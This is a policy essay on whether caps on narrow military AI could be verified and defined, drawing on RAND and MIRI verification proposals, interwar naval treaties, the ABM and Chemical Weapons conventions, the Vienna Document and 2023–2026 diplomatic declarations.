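Engineers have proposed ways to check AI computation without handing over code or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to provide evidence even if the others fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys similar tools and estimates how long each would take to develop.

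Both works study large projects. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Scher and Thiergart leave narrow systems to other researchers. The second column of the table therefore extends their findings to a case they did not study in detail.

| Tool | Could it identify a narrow military workload? | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 and 2025 |
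|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | No | Under a year for inspections, two to four years for remote location checks |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if it covers the training data | Basic versions exist, but making them secure against a state would take years |
| Network taps | Possibly, but the analysis is an unsolved problem | Early research |
| Bandwidth limits | No | Under a year |
| Re-running part of a computation | Yes, if the owner supplies the code and data | One to five years |
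| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, if staff know the purpose and report it | Available now, with uncertain results |

Under a chip inventory, each state would declare its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would check the identity of a random sample and use cameras to confirm that the chips stayed in place. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced chips when Scher and Thiergart wrote, so inspectors could follow new chips from production onwards. A chip could also prove its rough location by answering signals from servers at known places. A reply within two milliseconds would put the chip within about 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. Armed forces might accept an inventory because it reveals nothing about the work a chip does, but this also means inspectors couldn't use it to tell whether a chip was detecting submarines or forecasting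 the weather.

**Hardware attestation** lets a chip certify what it has done. Secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved system software. That software could record the code, data and model used in each job and sign the record with a secret key. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let an inspector's program test a model without either side being able to read the other's files. For example, the program might check whether the training data included submarine recordings and report only yes or no. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this approach for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

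A yes-or-no answer would ease the trade-off considerably if both sides trusted the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a determined state, and they estimate that replacing four million of them would cost about $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a small secure processor beside each existing chip, in a box that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could develop this in one to two years, then produce and install it in about another year. A navy would still have to be sure that the added processor could not spy on its computers or switch them off in a war.

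Inspectors could monitor a data center's network by attaching taps that record samples of the data passing between chips, then comparing the samples with what the owner declared. A tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a small part of the traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to reconstruct a whole workload from such samples.

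Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising in the near term. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, for example, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still run text models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. This would work much better for a generality limit than for a narrow cap, because 128 H100 chips could train an image recogniser the size of ResNet-50 in about a minute.

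One way to check compliance is to re-run part of a model's training. The owner would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. A separate computing centre trusted by both sides would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check that the results matched. It could then test the declared data and model for anything the treaty forbade. The inspecting state would supply and operate the chips, while the inspected state would control what information left the building. This could identify a narrow military model, but the inspected state would have to bring some of its most sensitive military files into a building where a rival runs the equipment.

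Inspectors would also have to check that no work went undeclared. They could use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done, then subtract the work they had verified. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 98% of the chips' time in a 30-day month. The remaining 2% is 144,000 chip-hours, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That is a fifth of the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training, but it would be enough to train tens of thousands of image recognisers the size of ResNet-50. A margin of error that is tolerable under a generality limit could therefore make a narrow cap unenforceable.

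Inspectors could interview staff to learn what a system is for, which they can't learn from a power meter. They could hold the interviews regularly and in private, ask questions within an agreed scope, and offer rewards or asylum to anyone who reported a violation. Regular interviews would also keep a whistleblower from standing out. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so many people would have to stay silent to keep a project of that size secret. But a target recogniser might need only a small team with security clearances, and the team's members could go to prison for discussing it unless their government had authorised the interviews.

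A country can gather intelligence on another without its permission, so the two don't have to negotiate access. But it would usually need an informant or an intercepted message to learn about a small military model.

Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could read the code, for example, which would require no new hardware. This method is available soonest, but at a military site it would also expose the most. An independent inspectorate could help if both sides trusted it to report violations and keep everything else secret, but a state might not trust it, given that the Iraq inspections were infiltrated.

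Baker and colleagues suggest an AI auditor that could study confidential files, report a short answer and then have its memory erased. AI agents can now carry out much longer technical investigations than when they proposed this, so the option is closer to practical. The two governments would still need to agree on who builds the auditor and confirm that it has no hidden loyalty.

### Three inspections or seven

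Even with good tools, governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Daley illustrates this with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about acceptable uncertainty rather than seismological findings. Inspections offered reassurance, but also opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

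Daley draws three warnings for AI from the history of arms control. The first, taken from Coe and Vaynman, is that evidence of compliance also contains secrets. The second is that better monitoring can increase both assurance and spying. The third is that a series of harmless-looking reports might together reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, power data and hiring records, and future AI might extract more from the stored reports than anyone can today.

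His third warning is that politicians decide what counts as adequate verification. Opponents of a test ban emphasised that a state might muffle an underground explosion, while supporters emphasised how difficult that would be. Both sides made technical claims, but science alone could not settle how much risk was acceptable. In disputes over AI, some objections to verification will expose real defects, and others will come from people who want no agreement.

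Daley argues that the three problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts inspectors' access, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Domestic critics in the other state use those doubts to demand stronger proof, which requires more access. More powerful analysis does not necessarily help, because the inspected state must assume that inspectors will learn more from whatever it shows them.

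To slow this cycle, Daley proposes "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would test what an analyst could infer from repeated reports, or from combining them with other data. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but he considers it conjecture that large AI data centres could meet this standard against a hostile state.

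The sensor at the missile factory was an early filter of this kind. It could identify a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. A similar filter for narrow military AI would be harder to build, because a detailed test of a target recogniser shows which targets it misses. The test would have to report only whether the system passed, and the owner would have to trust that nothing else leaked.

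The cycle Daley describes is plausible, but states have sometimes escaped it. The joint nuclear experiment of 1988 helped end a long dispute over test yields because the United States and the Soviet Union measured the same explosions. Daley wants joint trials of AI monitoring before governments settle their negotiating positions. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas later used in the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter testing cycles.

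### What 128 treaties can show

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, drawn from a database at Uppsala University. It sorts them into four levels of oversight: verification by an independent body, reports by the states themselves, consultation, and none. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

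These figures support the view that strong verification is unusual and that states cannot count on it. They do not show that inspection has become impossible or that agreements without it fail. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a treaty may lack inspectors because it does not need them, as with the interwar limits on warships. The database also leaves out proposals that states abandoned because they could not agree on inspections, so its totals cannot be used to test whether the trade-off makes arms control rare.

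The exact numbers warrant caution. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and doesn't explain how each treaty was classified. It introduces its count for the 1990s with a list that includes SALT and the INF Treaty, both of which came earlier. One heading gives 40% as the share of regulated weapons with no oversight, but the figure is a share of agreements, and one agreement may cover many weapons or very few. The analysis also omits the total number of agreements signed in each decade, so the drop to zero may partly reflect fewer new treaties overall.

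Wan and colleagues attribute the successes to a period of mutual trust and high mutual vulnerability, which they think has ended. But an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones. According to a summary from the New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make adversaries more willing to cooperate.

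The companion study *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, although it covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the researchers found that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. For example, they counted the depth of inspectors' access more heavily than the inspectors' independence.

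The strongest verification systems mostly came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, which had similar reasons and means to inspect each other. That is somewhat encouraging for a US-China cap on AI that tracks submarines, but less so for a cap on small armed drones, which dozens of countries own. The researchers expect states to accept reporting duties and reviews triggered by specific events more readily than deep access to AI systems and training data. Those measures could help monitor the largest general models, but a rival would still have no direct way to check what a small military model had learned.

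## Can the decisive military uses of AI be listed in advance?

Even perfect inspectors can check only the systems that a treaty names, and an army can put its effort into others. To avoid this coverage problem, negotiators would have to list in advance every field in which narrow AI could prove decisive. They may leave a field out because nobody foresaw its importance or because they could not agree on a limit. The cap then pushes money and talent towards the fields they left out.

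How much substitution weakens a cap depends on how good the substitutes are. Suppose a state would have spent $10 billion on AI that finds submarines, but a cap limits it to $2 billion. It spends the other $8 billion in the best field the treaty does not cover. If a dollar buys half as much military advantage there, the state still gets the equivalent of $6 billion, so the cap has removed 40% of the advantage instead of 80%. If a dollar buys just as much, the cap has removed nothing. Rivals could even end up less safe if the new field is harder to monitor or more useful in a surprise attack.

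### What the Washington treaty left out

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear example. Its text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), set eventual limits on each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers): 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. A country could build as many other warships as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches.

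The negotiators knew about this gap. According to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then felt unable to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for the limits on size and guns. A treaty on military AI could easily have the same kind of gap, because states will refuse to list the fields they most want to keep.

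Navies soon built ships up to the treaty limits. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, judged the heavy cruiser of the period to be almost entirely a product of those limits. Its designers wanted the most powerful ship that would not count as a capital ship. Time magazine called the result a "super-cruiser". Between 1922 and 1927 the five powers built roughly 650,000 tons of ships in the classes that had no limit on total tonnage, and Japan built about 40% of that.

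Some of these ships would have been built anyway. Fanning notes that American naval planners had proposed ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the conference met, because they admired a large British class and needed ships with enough range for the Pacific. In his *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations*, President Calvin Coolidge (1927) thought it natural that competition "stifled" in battleships and carriers would eventually appear in other ships, but he did not believe competitive building had begun. The treaty probably did more to set the size of the new cruisers than to create demand for them.

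The treaty left another gap by counting a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons. Japan therefore designed an 8,000-ton carrier, the *Ryujo*, which would not count against its allowance. According to History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)*, the navy then decided that 24 aircraft were too few and added a second hangar without enlarging the ship, which left it unstable.

### The repair of 1930

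A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed to limit the remaining classes of warship. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed most of the gaps eight years after the first treaty.

| Type | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers above 10,000 tons | Total tonnage | Total tonnage |
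| Smaller carriers | No total | Count towards the carrier total |
| Cruisers | No total | Total tonnage, and a maximum number with large guns |
| Destroyers | No total | Total tonnage |
| Submarines | No total | 52,700 tons for each country |
| Surface warships of 600 tons or less | No total | Exempt |
| Naval aircraft | No limit | No limit |

The new totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the treaty included an "escalator" clause. If a country outside the limits built enough ships to endanger one of the three, the threatened state could exceed its totals after notifying the other two, which could then build in proportion.

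Effort again shifted to weapons the treaty did not limit. Japan designed torpedo boats to fit the 600-ton exemption and gave them so many weapons for their size that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934. Its navy also turned to aircraft. In 1931 the navy's aviation budget rose by 9%, although its total budget fell by 24%.

The drafters did foresee one decisive weapon, the aircraft carrier. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped carriers even though they were so new that it classed all existing ones as "experimental". But it also let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga* were converted under this exemption, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Identifying the right weapon in advance was therefore not enough, because the cap was generous and the exemption provided hulls for large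 carriers.

The navies also sometimes guessed wrong about where to shift their effort. Hall finds that the heavy cruisers were of little use in the Second World War, which had few of the gun battles they were built for. He considers aviation, radar and anti-submarine methods the period's most important advances in naval technology. The treaties did not restrict any of these except through their limits on carriers.

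### A closed list

The simplest way to draft a cap on narrow military AI is a closed list, which the parties can change only by amending the treaty. Every state would know what it had given up. The list would need a definition and a unit of measurement for each field, but Finke warns that nobody yet has a specification of AI capability levels that withstands attempts to get around it.

No published treaty draft appears to contain a list of narrow military systems to cap. A plausible one might have seven entries:

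| Entry | Similar civilian work | A way around the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Finding flaws in order to repair them | Call the tool a defensive scanner |
| Targeting | Recognising vehicles for self-driving cars | Map every vehicle and let a second program choose among them |
| Submarine detection | Tracking whales and ships by sound | Train a model of ordinary ocean noise |
| Missile defence | Tracking satellites and debris | Develop the software at a space agency |
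| Intelligence analysis | Search, translation and fraud detection | Buy commercial office software |
| Weapons design | Drug discovery and aircraft engineering | Develop the method on a civilian product |
| Persuasion | Advertising and election campaigns | Hire a marketing company |

The submarine entry shows that a definition might miss many models with military uses. A marine research institute could train a model to predict the normal sounds of a stretch of ocean, such as waves, whales, shrimp and cargo ships, without using any recordings of submarines. A navy could then run the model on live recordings and examine the sounds it failed to predict, some of which would come from submarines. A rule against training on submarine recordings would not cover this model. A rule against all models of ocean sound would cover it, but would also stop much harmless science.

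Each entry on the list has to be defined either narrowly, which leaves similar military uses unrestricted, or broadly, which also restricts civilian work that no government would give up. "Intelligence analysis" is probably unusable as an entry because it would cover any program that summarises documents.

The list also omits jamming, air combat, supply planning, and the design of decoys and camouflage. Any of these could matter in a conventional war, and supply planning could matter in a nuclear one. A program that learns how fuel, food and spare parts move around a country might reveal where mobile missile launchers are likely to stop, though its makers would describe it as logistics software.

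Two of the entries, weapons design and persuasion, may belong in a different agreement. Kreps and colleagues report James Fearon's view that the larger danger from general AI is that it would help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or subvert whole societies. These two entries are the closest to that danger. A cap on the AI that armies hold would not apply to such groups, but the main ban would restrict the general models Fearon has in mind.

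Relabelling would be a risk even with perfect definitions. The Soviet Union tried to avoid having tanks counted by transferring their units to the navy, and a government could move a software project to a civilian agency more easily.

### A list that experts can amend

Negotiators could instead let a technical body update the list. The Washington treaty had an early, slow version of this. It called for a conference about eight years after the treaty took effect to consider "possible technical and scientific developments" (UK Foreign Office text).

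The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a faster procedure for changing its schedules, the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Any member can propose a change. The executive council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it, and the recommendation takes effect if no member objects within another 90 days. If a member does object, all the members decide at a conference.

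Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules of chemicals after attackers used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling rate, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would grow more than fiftyfold in that time.

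An amendable list for AI would require experts who know what armies are developing and a voting rule that rivals accept, and both would be hard to get. To learn about a secret new field, the experts would depend mainly on the state leading it. That state could block the addition if every member had to agree, but under majority voting the great powers would probably refuse to join or insist on a right to opt out. The United States took more than eight years to apply the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, which had a more modest aim.

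Finke suggests a two-stage limit on frontier AI. The restrictions would apply from the start, while a new organisation spent five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. The parties would then have to accept its proposals, extend the agreement by two years or end it. An agreement on military AI could begin with two or three named fields and have a similar organisation study which others to add. But five years is a long time in AI, and the states ahead in an unlisted field would have good reason to let the talks fail.

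### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls that define AI technologies one by one. They list 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

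The draft shows that a government can write a list of AI technologies when it doesn't need other states to agree to the definitions. China can revise its definitions when they go out of date and can act before they are final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

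This export control has limits as a model for a treaty. It does not restrict what China's own forces build. Its exemption for remote access would seriously weaken a military cap, since an army that uses a model through an interface gets much of the benefit of owning it. The exemption for public technology makes sense in an export rule, because a state cannot withdraw what everyone already has, but a published method for recognising images is just as useful in a weapon as a secret one. A military cap would have to specify what the systems do, which is the harder part of the definition.

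### Banning by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, whether or not they are listed in its schedules. It exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement, but only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule.

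This is useful for chemicals such as chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because waterworks and factories use huge amounts of it. A barrel of chlorine dropped on a town is still a chemical weapon, and international investigators have treated such attacks in Syria as chemical weapons use. The Novichok used in Salisbury was also illegal before anyone listed it. The schedules determine where inspectors go and what states must report, so omitting a chemical weakens inspection but does not make the chemical legal as a weapon.

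A treaty on AI could copy this structure. It might forbid any AI developed to locate or disable another party's nuclear forces, whatever the method, so nobody would have to foresee each technique. It might also attach a list of activities to inspect, such as training on sonar recordings. The ocean-noise model would then be legal at the research institute but illegal in a naval operations room.

This would require evidence of purpose, which is easier to find for chemicals. If a state holds 500 tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients and has no industry that uses them, inspectors have reason to suspect a weapons programme. Quantity is much weaker evidence for software, since one copy is enough for military use. Inspectors would have to infer the purpose from the training data, the tests, who received the results and any connections to weapons. Much of this is the information that armed forces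 are least willing to show.

The chemical convention also differs legally from a cap on narrow military AI. It bans a whole class of weapon, so proof that a toxic chemical is meant as a weapon is usually enough to show a violation. A cap on narrow military AI would leave most military purposes legal and would have to distinguish them from the restricted ones. For example, navies hunt attack submarines to protect their own ships, and the same software may find missile submarines. A criterion based on purpose is also hard to turn into a numerical limit. It can be used to forbid a purpose, but a treaty that allowed each side 50 systems for that purpose would still need a rule for counting them.

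### A clause for technologies that do not exist yet

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, their negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptor missiles, so they added Agreed Statement D. Under it, if either side created missile defences "based on other physical principles", with components that could substitute for interceptors, launchers or radars, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion and agreement.

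By the 1980s, the two governments had different plans for such technology. President Ronald Reagan wanted to develop defences in space, possibly using lasers. Article V of the treaty banned each side from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. On the traditional reading, this ban applied to every technology. Statement D covered the remaining category, fixed defences on land, and barred either side from deploying new kinds until both had agreed on limits.

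In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the ABM Treaty, which the State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had worked out. Sofaer argued that because the treaty defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, Article V covered only those components. On his reading, Statement D was the only rule for lasers, and it restricted their deployment but not their development or testing. He reasoned that the negotiators would not have needed the statement if the treaty already covered new technology.

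Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected this reading. Senator Sam Nunn reached the same conclusion in 1987 after studying the records of the negotiations and of the Senate's approval. The administration said it would keep its programme within the traditional limits for the time being, and Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond them. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

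The traditional reading seems better, since the word "currently" suggests that the components could change while the definition stayed the same. But the dispute lasted eight years and arose between officials of one country who could read the same files. A similar clause on AI would have to settle two points that Sofaer exploited: whether a new system is forbidden or allowed while the parties negotiate, and whether the rule covers development and testing. A ban on deployment alone would do little, since armies can install a tested program quickly.

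Statement D also covered only new ways of doing something the treaty already limited. A clause modelled on it would cover a new way of finding submarines, perhaps from satellite pictures of the sea surface, if the treaty already limited submarine detection, but not the use of AI in a field that nobody had thought to limit.

### Would a partial list be enough?

Someone who mainly fears nuclear war could reply that a treaty need only cover the fastest routes to a disarming strike. Fearon's account supports this reply, because in it a disarming strike fails if any one kind of nuclear force survives. If the attacker has only a 10% chance of finding all the submarines, its overall chance of success is at most 10%, however good its AI becomes at destroying the other forces.

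The list could therefore focus on protecting one force, such as missile submarines. An attacker could defeat these in three main ways, by finding them, cutting them off from the leaders who give the order to fire, or shooting down their missiles. That suggests listing submarine detection, intrusion into nuclear command networks, and missile defence. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this combination as a limit on AI. The list could omit many other military uses, because AI work that shifted to supply planning or small drones would not by itself threaten the submarines.

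Verification is the weakest part of such a list. Satellites can detect a missile defence system's radars and interceptors, but not improvements in their software. Outsiders can observe little in the other two fields. The list would also have to differ between countries. A state that keeps few submarines at sea depends more on its mobile launchers, which an adversary would try to find using satellite images, intercepted signals and perhaps logistics data. Analysing these is much harder to separate from ordinary military and civilian work. A list built around nuclear forces would also offer little to Taiwan or Poland.

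The naval treaties give the idea modest support. Hall credits the limits on capital ships with saving money, slowing changes in design and helping Britain and the United States avoid a ruinous race, though rivalry continued in other classes of ship. He also concludes that the system's collapse showed it was vulnerable because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The partial list worked best between two countries that had little reason to fight each other.

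Restricting general AI would make a partial list safer. If one military use were capped, an army with a powerful general model could switch the model to another use within days. An army with only narrow systems would need new data, a new team and new tests for each switch, which would give its rivals more time to notice and amend the list. This advantage would be smaller at first because existing general models would remain in use.

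## Would declarations and confidence-building measures do instead?

States that cannot agree on what to cap can still adopt confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion without limiting forces, for example through notification or data exchange. They can also make declarations, which are public promises about conduct, usually without legal force. Both are much easier to agree on than caps because a state can join either and go on building as many drones or targeting programs as it likes.

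Declarations and confidence-building measures also address a different fear from the one behind the pairing argument, which concerns an advantage that a rival seeks deliberately. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also published Scharre and Lamberth's study, makes the case for AI measures as ways to build trust and prevent inadvertent war, which every country has an interest in avoiding. Information helps mainly when a fear is exaggerated. If a government fears that a rival's AI can find its submarines, an official notice that the AI exists will not calm it.

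### How the Vienna Document works

The most developed set of such measures for armies is the Vienna Document. European and North American governments adopted it on 17 November 1990, two days before the signing of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It is a political commitment, not a treaty. The current version dates from 2011 and applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, though in Russia it covers only the territory west of the Urals.

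| Measure | What each state agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Data exchange | List its units, troops and major weapons every December |
| Notification | Give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Observation | Invite the other members to watch an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspection | Accept up to three inspections of its territory a year |
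| Evaluation visits | Let visitors check its data at up to 15 units a year, depending on how many it has |
| Consultation | Answer questions about unusual military activity within 48 hours |

A country that bought 1,000 extra tanks would only have to report them. The document sets a few loose limits on exercises, such as at most one with more than 40,000 troops every three years, but it doesn't limit the size of an army.

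It also has a large exception for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. The state need not announce these exercises in advance, and it has to invite observers only if they last more than 72 hours.

### Its record with Russia

On 26 February 2014, as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, President Vladimir Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. Russia did not have to give the usual 42 days' notice, because the Vienna Document exempts exercises called without warning to the troops involved. Ukraine then invited military observers from other OSCE states, but armed men kept them out of Crimea. In April, separatists in the eastern Ukrainian town of Sloviansk seized a German-led inspection team and held it for eight days.

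The thresholds also caused disputes. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the level at which they would have had to invite observers from every member. Western governments thought that Zapad and the exercises linked to it involved several times as many. They proposed lower thresholds and more inspections, but changes need consensus and Russia refused.

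On 11 February 2022, in the last test of these measures before the full-scale invasion, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain its build-up near the border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed. It had also turned down inspections that winter, citing Covid-19. It invaded on 24 February and stopped sending its annual data in 2023.

The Vienna Document was never likely to stop a government that had decided to attack. Its defenders can fairly say that Russia's silence was a warning, but newspapers had already published satellite photographs of the troops. A state's neighbours would have much less evidence with which to check its account of its targeting AI.

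### Who has signed up to what on military AI?

No declaration on military AI so far requires states to exchange data or admit observers, as the Vienna Document does. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Its ten commitments include legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early draft included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left it out.

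By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Its current status is unclear. The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced it, but has voted against related texts at the United Nations.

A second series of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. In Seoul the next year, 61 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The declaration was somewhat more concrete than the earlier texts but still not binding.

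UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI have much wider support, partly because they commit states to very little. Bruun and colleagues report that the Assembly adopted two in December 2025. One encouraged states to finish the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The other arranged three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026.

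| Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, 2023 | More than 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Yes, as leader | No |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | 61 states | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
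| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | No | No |

The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the change of administration and partly to geopolitical tension and objections to the wording. American support for a declaration has depended a good deal on who is president. A government can also stop supporting a treaty, but it has to make a formal decision to leave.

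In a June 2025 report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and he encouraged regional confidence-building measures designed for AI. He had received 49 submissions on military AI, 31 of them from states. A similar request about autonomous weapons the year before drew replies from 73 states, which suggests that many governments have not yet worked out a position on military AI as a whole.

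### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the clearest joint promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the pledge in its written account of the meeting. The pledge limits how AI is used but provides no way to check compliance. It covers only the final decision, so either country could still use AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response.

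The next written commitments came from Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with a session due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no limits on weapons. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

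Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

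The difference matters a lot for narrow weapons. The first version might forbid a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow it because one strike is not a major operation. Even in a major operation, a general who ordered the offensive would be "involved" if machines chose every target afterwards.

The military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from either government, so those statements can't settle which version is right. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A more formal agreement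 looked unlikely that week, since Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The UN decision of 21 November 2026

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The meeting was the seventh review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and whose members decide by consensus. Experts now have two years to "elaborate" an agreement, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

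Many of them had wanted a good deal more. In October, seven countries from Europe, Latin America and the Pacific asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat who was to chair the relevant committee then proposed a slower schedule of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). By Automated Decision Research's count, more than 70 states already accepted the experts' existing text as a basis for negotiation (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

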